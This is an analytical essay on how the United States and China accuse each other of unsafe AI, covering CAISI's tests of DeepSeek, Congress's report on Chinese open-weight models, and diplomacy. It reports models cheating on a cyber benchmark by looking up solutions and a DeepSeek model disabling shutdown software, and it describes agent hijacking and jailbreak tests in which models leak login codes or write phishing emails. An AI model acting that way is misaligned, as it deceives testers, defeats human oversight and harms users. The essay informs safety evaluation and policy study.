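# How the United States and China Each Blame the Other for Unsafe AI

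## The two charges and the dangers they refer to

The United States and China lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and officials in each country describe the other's AI as unsafe. American officials mostly criticise China's models, which they say are weakly protected against abuse, censored, and directed by the Chinese state. Chinese officials mostly criticise American behaviour, saying that companies race for profit and that Washington treats AI as a means to dominance and confrontation. Both governments also say that humans must keep control of AI.

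NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, is an example of the American charge. It reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body within NIST that tests AI models, found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek easier to abuse than American ones. It also quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His warning covered all foreign AI, although the evaluation included only three Chinese models, all from DeepSeek.

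The Chinese charge sounds quite different. In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called on the industry to slow its most advanced work, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that a Chinese advantage would threaten US national security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports the reply of Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only get in the way of governing AI well. As Xinhua reported the briefing, Guo objected to how Americans talk and compete, and mentioned no model or technical fault.

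### Misuse, propaganda and loss of control

Both charges can be true, because one country's models can be poorly protected while the other country's companies rush. It takes some care to tell which danger an accusation refers to.

Much of the American charge concerns misuse, the harm that people do with an AI system through attacks, fraud, weapons or repression. Developers try to prevent it with safeguards: training and technical measures that should make a model refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. Jailbreaking is wording a request so that a model answers what its developer trained it to refuse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that this had become harder, but that users could still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. (More than 100 experts contributed to their review, and governments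 nominated an advisory panel. The printed list of nominating countries includes China and does not include the United States.)

Agent hijacking targets AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. An attacker plants instructions in an email, a website or a code repository that the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of doing the user's task. For example, according to NIST, it might send out the user's sensitive data or run malicious code. The user is the victim of a hijacking, unlike in jailbreaking, where the user is usually the one manipulating the model.

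Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Such models are useful to researchers and to companies without much money. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall them, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where nobody is monitoring. DeepSeek publishes its models this way, and so do some American developers, including OpenAI with gpt-oss, one of the American models in CAISI's comparison.

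Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and they class it as a malfunction rather than malicious use. For this to happen, a system would need certain abilities, such as hiding its actions from monitors, carrying out long plans and resisting attempts to switch it off, and a tendency to use them against human intentions. People would also have to deploy it with enough access and permissions to do damage. Some experts find the scenario implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause it, but their evidence dates from before December 2025, so the judgement does not cover the models of 2026.

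One way to keep the dangers apart is to ask who wants the harmful result.

| What the model does | Kind of danger | Who wants the result |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a criminal write malware | Misuse, perhaps after jailbreaking | The user |
| Follows instructions hidden in a web page | Misuse through agent hijacking | An outside attacker |
| Repeats state propaganda to ordinary users | Censorship and political influence | The state, or a developer that complies with it |
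| Resists shutdown | Loss of control | Usually nobody |

Only the model in the last row is out of control. The propaganda model may be doing what its developer intended, which is nearly the opposite problem. The remedies also differ, since better refusals help against criminals but don't correct a slanted answer on Taiwan. Neither a refusal nor a balanced answer shows whether a model would evade its overseers.

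CAISI's announcement covers hijacking, jailbreaking and Communist Party narratives, but not loss of control. Loss of control is an awkward subject for the American side because it requires advanced abilities, so the question arises first for the most capable models, which by CAISI's account were American.

The dangers are connected in places, but only indirectly. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody might deliberately instruct an AI system to undermine human control, so a model whose safeguards anyone can remove could contribute to a loss of control as well as to crime. They also describe how competition can push companies to spend less on safeguards that are slow or costly to build, so the racing that China complains about could lead to a flaw in an actual model. But a model that is easy to jailbreak is not necessarily likely to escape control, and we cannot tell which precaution a company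 skipped just from knowing that it was in a hurry.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate headings for open-weight models and loss of control. The worry about open-weight models is that risks spread irreversibly across borders once a developer releases the weights. The worry about loss of control is that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight.

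People disagree about which danger comes first, and the disagreement does not follow national lines. A deputy director of American studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, complained in Huanqiu (2026), the Chinese edition of the newspaper Global Times, that international debate dwells on whether models have their own consciousness and underrates the more pressing risk of deliberate misuse. CAISI's testers have similar priorities. An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, is more pessimistic. It suggests that warnings of shared danger fail to produce cooperation because countries now compete over how to define AI risk.

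Translation also causes confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*. A Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may want to prevent catastrophic accidents, protect models from hackers, or remove politically sensitive content. An American who reads "AI safety" in the English version cannot tell which.

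### Who speaks for each government

Official US statements on this subject come from the White House, the Commerce Department (including NIST and CAISI), the Treasury and congressional committees. These bodies may disagree, and a committee's report does not commit the president to its position. Official Chinese statements come from the Foreign Ministry, other ministries and three state media outlets: the news agency Xinhua; People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee; and Global Times, a more combative paper from the People's Daily group.

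It makes sense to count Chinese newspapers as official, as the accounts of a May 2024 meeting between the two governments in Geneva show. China's Foreign Ministry published its account on the social media platform WeChat, and Geopolitechs, a site on technology and geopolitics, translated it in full. The Chinese government's English website ran *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), by the state broadcaster CGTN. The two accounts make the same points in the same order, including a protest against American restrictions, except that CGTN's omits the list of attendees.

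Global Times mixes official statements with commentary. Its *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) starts with a Foreign Ministry spokesperson's words, then moves to an unnamed "Chinese expert". In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) asked whether declaring a winner of the AI race would make shared AI risks disappear, and answered in the newspaper's own voice, "Clearly, it would not." Such passages are decent evidence of what Beijing is content to see in print, but weaker evidence of its policy.

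Think tanks and academics in both countries are outside government but often have close ties to it. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assessed the national security risks of China's advanced AI. Remler had previously led AI policy in the State Department office whose acting head, Seth Center, co-led the American delegation to Geneva. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the China AI Safety and Development Association as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises its government. Its prominent members include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The association's leaders say they have the government's support. Carnegie found this credible but could not establish the association's exact relationship with the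 government.

Company leaders have more influence in Washington than in Beijing. Sheehan writes that technology executives often dominate American debates on AI policy, whereas in China academics fill the advisory bodies and business leaders are neither eager nor able to shape public debate. Some American executives have also pushed the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, appealed to President Trump with the words "America Must Win the AI War". Chinese officials respond to executives' opinions even though these are not government policy. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), for example, reports the Foreign Ministry's reply to Amodei.

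### Before 2025

The recklessness charge is the claim that AI is dangerous chiefly because the rival country's developers or government are careless. Analysts made this charge well before either government tested the other's models. In May 2023, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, both then at CNAS, published an influential American version, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, in *Foreign Affairs*. The essay opens with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. While the superpowers worried about nuclear war, a flawed reactor and a series of operator errors caused the worst nuclear catastrophe of the era, and authoritarian mismanagement made it worse.

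Drexel and Kelley explained their reasoning in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. Kelley said that about four in five Chinese people were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with roughly 35 per cent of Americans. Kelley saw danger in the causes of this optimism rather than in the optimism itself. These were a loose safety culture, a long record of mishandled crises, and "disaster amnesia", in which the state suppresses the memory of accidents to avoid a public backlash, so nobody learns from them. Drexel wanted international norms, ways to monitor dangerous work in Chinese laboratories, and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips.

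The argument is serious, but the evidence they gave Webster came almost entirely from outside AI. They cited the gene-editing scientist He Jiankui, the handling of COVID and SARS, and HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s. From these they inferred how the same political system would treat AI. They offered no test of a Chinese model and no comparison of what Chinese and American companies do before a release. Most of the accidents they described, such as a weapon mistaking a school for a bunker or a financial system relying too heavily on AI, were also smaller than loss of control.

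Kelley also doubted that people in China who warned about AI had much influence, and wondered whether Beijing's support for international standards was "all for show". Sheehan was more hopeful in an August 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute. The study traced how concern about extreme risks spread from Chinese scientists to official documents. In 2021 Wen Gao, a computer scientist who has lectured the party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that an AI system able to improve itself would bring catastrophe without sufficient countermeasures. That September an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to stay under human control. Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand in October 2023. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage that also covered biosafety, food and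 drugs.

Sheehan was cautious about how much this proved. The passage's position in the document suggested that it referred to large threats to the public, since the document dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Yet an official explainer covered jobs, privacy and international norms, while a commentary in People's Daily came much closer to the risks that Western researchers discuss. China may have signed an international declaration on AI risk in 2023 out of real worry, or only to stay involved in international discussions. Chinese AI companies also published little safety research compared with American ones, which supports Drexel and Kelley more directly than anything about COVID. And Chinese advisers often quoted a Communist Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

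Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, but the two governments described the agreement differently. Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the White House wrote of addressing the risks of advanced AI systems through talks, while the Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI alongside subjects such as counter-narcotics.

The Geneva meeting followed on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American side raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Watson did not say what kind of misuse, as Keaten and Chan noted in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024). The Chinese side protested against American "restrictions and repression", in CGTN's English wording. Washington was by then limiting China's access to advanced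 chips. The meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Neither government's public account mentioned loss of control.

Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records their agreement on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This time Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) reports the same commitment, adding that humans should have control "instead of AI".

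The commitment is narrow because it covers a single decision that people might hand to a machine. It therefore bears on the last condition that Bengio and colleagues list, which is where people deploy a system and what they permit it to do. It would not stop a model from getting out of control elsewhere, and neither account mentions a way to check that the other side complies. Still, Biden's national security adviser told reporters two months before Biden left office that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

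## The US government's 2025 tests of DeepSeek

Drexel and Kelley had called China careless with AI without testing any Chinese models. In September 2025, the US government published its tests of DeepSeek. The body that ran them began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025.

CAISI ran the tests under America's AI Action Plan, which President Trump issued in July 2025. According to NIST, the plan directs CAISI to study China's frontier, or most advanced, models and publish the results. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposts news, adds that the plan called for checking how closely these models follow state narratives. CAISI's other tasks include looking for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. The list has no matching task for American systems.

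CAISI tested three DeepSeek models. R1 had made the company famous in January 2025, R1-0528 was an update of it, and V3.1 was the most capable of the three. CAISI also tested four American models: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of GPT-5), and gpt-oss, the only open-weight model of the four. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) notes that the results filled 69 pages, and that DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the same week.

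### Hijacking, jailbreaking and party narratives

CAISI ran the hijacking tests with AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. According to an earlier NIST post, AgentDojo simulates four settings in which people might use an AI agent: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary job and includes one instruction planted by an attacker. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent follows the planted instruction, so lower is better.

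R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, on average followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

Press accounts of the full report give some of the rates at which the attacks worked. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, against 4 per cent for American models. In another set of tests, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Even at 4 per cent, an attacker who can try many times will sometimes succeed.

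In the jailbreaking test, CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests worded with a common jailbreaking technique and counted how many they responded to. R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent and the American reference models to 8 per cent. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100 per cent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 per cent for American models on requests about phishing, malware and similar subjects. R1-0528's 94 per cent is just below Ticong's range for DeepSeek, so the two sets of figures probably come from slightly different counts.

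A response to a malicious request is not always useful to a criminal, so CAISI's later method measures how much relevant detail a model gives as well as how often it complies. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese developer, describes a test with 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, in which CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. The 94 per cent figure from 2025 shows that R1-0528 usually complied, but it is weaker evidence of how much its answers would have helped.

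The 2025 announcement gives no sample sizes or margins of error for hijacking or jailbreaking. This hardly matters for jailbreaking, because the gap between 94 and 8 per cent is larger than any reasonable margin of error. The factor of 12 for hijacking is less certain because it comes from dividing by a small number, so a small error in that number can change the result considerably. For example, if the rates were 48 and 5 per cent rather than 48 and 4 per cent, the factor would be less than 10 instead of 12.

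No standard test of political censorship existed, so CAISI made one. It asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025 on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the scoring. Each question has a set of Communist Party talking points, and a model's score is the average percentage of them that its answers agree with.

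DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong reports that 5 per cent of V3.1's English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese answers agreed with misleading talking points, compared with 2 to 3 per cent of American models' answers. CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights, so the slant came from the models themselves rather than from a filter on DeepSeek's website, and companies that download DeepSeek to avoid Chinese servers still get it.

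### Whether the comparison was fair

The angriest criticism came from Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, who called the report a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025). He acknowledges that he has a stake in the matter because he makes "uncensored" models, which refuse very few requests. Several of his objections are still worth taking seriously.

One is that CAISI compared DeepSeek with closed American models and left out open ones such as Llama and Mistral. This is partly wrong, because gpt-oss is open-weight. But few accounts of the report mention how gpt-oss did, and the answer is awkward for the claim of American dominance. The Kimi K2 evaluation includes these scores, in per cent:

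| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
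| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and lost on the two cyber ones. It also beat Opus 4 at mathematics and was about level with it on GPQA. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight. The American lead in ability therefore came mostly from GPT-5, a closed model, though Opus 4 was also well ahead of V3.1 in cyber and software work.

How gpt-oss did on safeguards is less clear, because the announcement doesn't name the American models behind its averages. It refers to "frontier" models for hijacking and "reference" models for jailbreaking, so gpt-oss may count towards one average and not the other. If Ticong's range of 5 to 12 per cent includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model can refuse most jailbroken requests, and DeepSeek's openness doesn't explain its 94 per cent. Hartford says gpt-oss is "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives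 no measurements.

Closed models have another advantage because their developers can add system-level safeguards, such as separate programs that screen requests and answers, to those trained into the model. People who download an open-weight model get only the trained-in safeguards unless they add their own. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can download GPT-5 or Opus 4, so CAISI had to test them through a hosted service.

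According to the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI's 2026 tests ran American models as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards on, and Chinese open-weight models without any. NIST warns in the assessment that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

This comparison is fair for a business deciding what to install, since the business would get exactly what CAISI tested. It is a poor way to judge how careful the developers were in training, because it compares a model plus its filters with a bare model. CAISI could have tested the American models without their filters, since it used versions with system-level safeguards switched off for the capability tests in the same assessment. It left those safeguards on for the jailbreaking tests.

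Hartford also accuses NIST of conflating DeepSeek's app with its downloadable models. The app sends users' prompts to servers in China, while a downloaded model can run without sending data anywhere. He points out that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spying, and he invites readers to run the model and check that no data leaves their machine. But NIST's complaint in the announcement is about hijacking, not backdoors. A hijacked agent with access to someone's email can send data from that person's own computer to the attacker without any involvement from DeepSeek.

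Hartford has a better case on the narrative test. CAISI did not test whether American models repeat American official narratives, and had no reason to under its mandate. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether DeepSeek repeats its government's narratives unusually often or whether most models lean towards their own country's views. The finding about DeepSeek holds either way, and Hartford doesn't dispute it. He says that a model trained on Chinese data under Chinese censorship laws will naturally reflect Chinese views. If he is right, the slant is still a fault, but it comes from obeying the law rather than from carelessness.

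His complaint about private benchmarks is partly fair, because outsiders can't reproduce them. But secrecy also keeps developers from training on the questions, which would make their models look better than they are. That is a good reason to keep a programming test secret, but a weaker one for a test of political narratives, where the result depends on who decides what counts as misleading.

### Carelessness, money or open release

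Hartford attributes DeepSeek's poor results on jailbreaking to the company spending less on safety training, but he offers no figures. Even if he is right, spending little on safeguards is a choice for a company that can afford to build a strong model.

GLM-5.2 is a useful comparison because it is also Chinese and open-weight. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, and none worked. GLM-5.2 also refused most malicious cyber requests, with or without a jailbreak. It appeared to resist attacks that an automated system tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. So a fairly small Chinese company can publish an open-weight model that resists hijacking reasonably well; its developer, Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025. The comparison has limits, since GLM-5.2 came out about a year after R1-0528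 and Z.ai may have had better methods. Its safeguards were also patchy. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

Open release gives a developer less reason to train refusals, since there may seem little point in perfecting a lock that anyone can remove.

That excuse doesn't apply to hijacking, where the user is the victim and would want to keep the protection. DeepSeek's hijacking results are therefore better evidence of carelessness than its jailbreaking results, even though the 94 per cent figure for jailbreaking is more striking.

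Some later evidence suggests that DeepSeek neglected jailbreaking too. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a jailbreak already shared on social media for V3.2 still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in 2026. Others in China were working on the problem. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

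The hijacking gap also doesn't appear on every test. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) measured attacks on the resources that agents use, with several models running in the same agent software. The attacks succeeded 89.6 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 84.1 per cent against DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gray Swan ran a public hijacking competition, designed with CAISI, its British counterpart and several American AI companies. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts, and at least some succeeded against every model. American developers seem to have defended their models much better against the kinds of attack in AgentDojo, but those defences may not work against other kinds.

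### No test of loss of control

Neither CAISI's announcement nor the press accounts of the full report mention a test of loss of control. In the security failures that CAISI found, models followed instructions they should have rejected, either from users who jailbroke them or from third parties who hijacked agents built on them.

A separate CAISI study of cheating in tests comes a little closer to examining loss of control, and the American models did worse in it. In Cybench, a model has to break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. The study found three instances in which GPT-5 looked up the solution online and one in which OpenAI's older o3 did. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Four instances are too few to support a ranking, and cheating on an exercise is very different from escaping control. Still, people who worry about loss of control look for this sort of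 behaviour, in which a model reaches its goal in a way its testers did not intend.

CAISI's instructions do not list loss of control among the risks it should evaluate. The body has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its present duties. ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the Trump administration's name for AI in general since September 2026, and does not mean AI beyond human ability.) CAISSI's evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". With adversaries' systems, it must also consider backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group did test whether a DeepSeek model would disable software meant to shut it down, and found that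 it could.

### What Lutnick made of the results

Lutnick called the report "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". He said that American AI "dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness "isn't just technical", then warned against relying on foreign AI.

The testers were more careful than Lutnick. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes their disclaimers. CAISI called its results preliminary and said that its measurements were "known to have methodological limitations". The report also said that including a model was not an endorsement, "nor does it assert their superiority over any other model". Lutnick did assert such superiority in his statement in the agency's announcement.

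The tests support his claim that DeepSeek trails far behind when it is compared with GPT-5, especially in cyber work, but not when it is compared with gpt-oss. The warning about foreign AI in general is based on one company's models. In a separate post on X, which Tom's Hardware quotes, he added that "allowing our adversaries to control AI poses serious risks to our security". The tests did not examine who controls AI, and DeepSeek has arguably given up control of its models by letting anyone download and alter them.

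CAISI's science and Lutnick's politics overlap, though. NIST also said in its announcement that DeepSeek's shortcomings may pose a risk to US national security. No benchmark measured that risk. NIST inferred it from the models' weaknesses and from a rise of nearly 1,000 per cent in downloads of DeepSeek models since January 2025. The inference is plausible, and "may" is suitably cautious. CAISI also has a duty to promote American interests, which currently includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. That doesn't make its measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to want outsiders to repeat them.

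Adoption figures were more mixed than the warnings suggested. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. That was about 25 per cent more than the American open-weight model received in its first month. But people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1, judging by NIST's Kimi K2 evaluation, which compared downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face a month after each model's release. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

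People in Washington quickly put the report to use. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, who hoped the report would win bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said that the spread of such models was "like Huawei on steroids", a reference to the Chinese telecoms company that Washington had already restricted. The evidence supports LaHood's proposal better than it supports Lutnick's conclusion. An agency that deploys an easily hijacked AI agent takes a real risk, whatever one thinks of foreign AI in general. The same reasoning would apply to an American model that did as badly.

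### CAISI's later evaluations of DeepSeek

The 2025 results are for models that DeepSeek has since replaced. CAISI next reported on DeepSeek in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2. It repeated the narrative test with R1 and R1-0528 and added questions in Spanish and Arabic. R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking and R1-0528 each agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points. CAISI had by then enlarged its set of questions, and NIST warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones, so the rise from 12 per cent for V3.1 to about 26 per cent for R1-0528 is not evidence that DeepSeek's censorship got worse.

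NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) followed on 1 May 2026. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, with a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. Each model has an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

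DeepSeek reported better results, with V4 Pro performing as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI replied that DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, while CAISI had committed to its own set before seeing any results. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had led the American models in 2025.

The 2025 finding on cost had reversed by 2026. CAISI had reported that an American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35 per cent less than V3.1 for similar performance. In 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

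The V4 Pro evaluation contains no results on hijacking, jailbreaking or party narratives, so it neither confirms nor updates the numbers that had caused most of the alarm. It also doesn't include a statement from Lutnick. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 used DeepSeek V4 as a comparison and concluded that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. This suggests that DeepSeek was still behind on both. But CAISI had by then moved to HijackEval, its own private hijacking test, which uses different scenarios from AgentDojo's, so the new results can't replace the factor of 12.

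CAISI has since turned to other Chinese developers. Its publications list in December 2026 shows no later evaluation devoted to DeepSeek. The newer entries include one on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with Britain.

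## Congress on Chinese open-weight models and copying

While CAISI tested how Chinese models behave, members of Congress have worried more about how many Americans rely on them. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House China and homeland security committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with a classified annex. They argue that Chinese open-weight models have spread through the American economy because they are cheap and work well, and that this spread is dangerous.

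The chairmen first wrote in April 2026 to the rental company Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes their claim that the two companies threatened critical infrastructure by building on "Chinese Communist AI models". They were more understanding in July, when they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) reports that they recognised American companies might choose such models for their abilities, lower costs and easier customisation. All three companies handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff.

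### From a low price to a danger

The first of the report's five findings is that American businesses already use the models widely, though much of this use is hard to track. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees say Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. The second finding attributes the models' popularity to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones.

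IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the three companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would not reveal this use. Anysphere built its flagship coding model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot AI model, and the public learned this only because an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

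Finding 3 is that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying American models. Finding 4 is that Beijing promotes open release to make other countries dependent on Chinese models, and that Chinese developers have begun to charge users who depend on them. Finding 5 is that the risks grow as the models become more capable, and that ordinary evaluations may miss some of their behaviour.

Together, the committees' findings amount to an argument that copying and state support keep prices low, low prices attract users, and those users come to depend on suppliers who answer to Beijing. The suppliers can then change their terms, while flaws and political slants spread unseen through American products. The committees have good evidence that use of the models is spreading. Their evidence that users come to depend on them is weaker, because DoorDash told the committees that it could replace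 most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and that only one, embedded in a larger system, might take up to six months.

There is some evidence of a deliberate strategy. The chairmen note, in the text that the House Homeland Security Committee published, that China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption improves the models and brings further adoption.

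But a government can encourage a trend without directing it. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found a wide range of actors behind China's open-weight models, with varied commercial strategies that may not last. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar who testified to Moolenaar's committee in April, said that Chinese policymakers cared more about putting AI to use than about reaching artificial general intelligence. A government with that aim would want cheap, widely used models even if it had no plan to make foreigners dependent on them.

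The committees also looked at Chinese military purchasing. In July, military buyers asked for DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, and a separate project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. Large American companies, including Airbnb, use some of the same model families. The military requests are good evidence that the models are useful to an army, but not that the army can reach Airbnb's copies. Downloaded models suit an isolated network because they need no contact with their maker.

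### The Huawei comparison

The chairmen's foreword compares the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about this equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* that Chinese telecoms companies still had footholds in American networks despite this programme.

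The comparison with phone network equipment works well for how the technology spreads, but less well for who controls it afterwards. Network equipment carries other people's traffic, and its operator often relies on the manufacturer for updates. A downloaded model doesn't need its developer to keep running, so Airbnb's assistant would still work if Alibaba closed. The committees also accept that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

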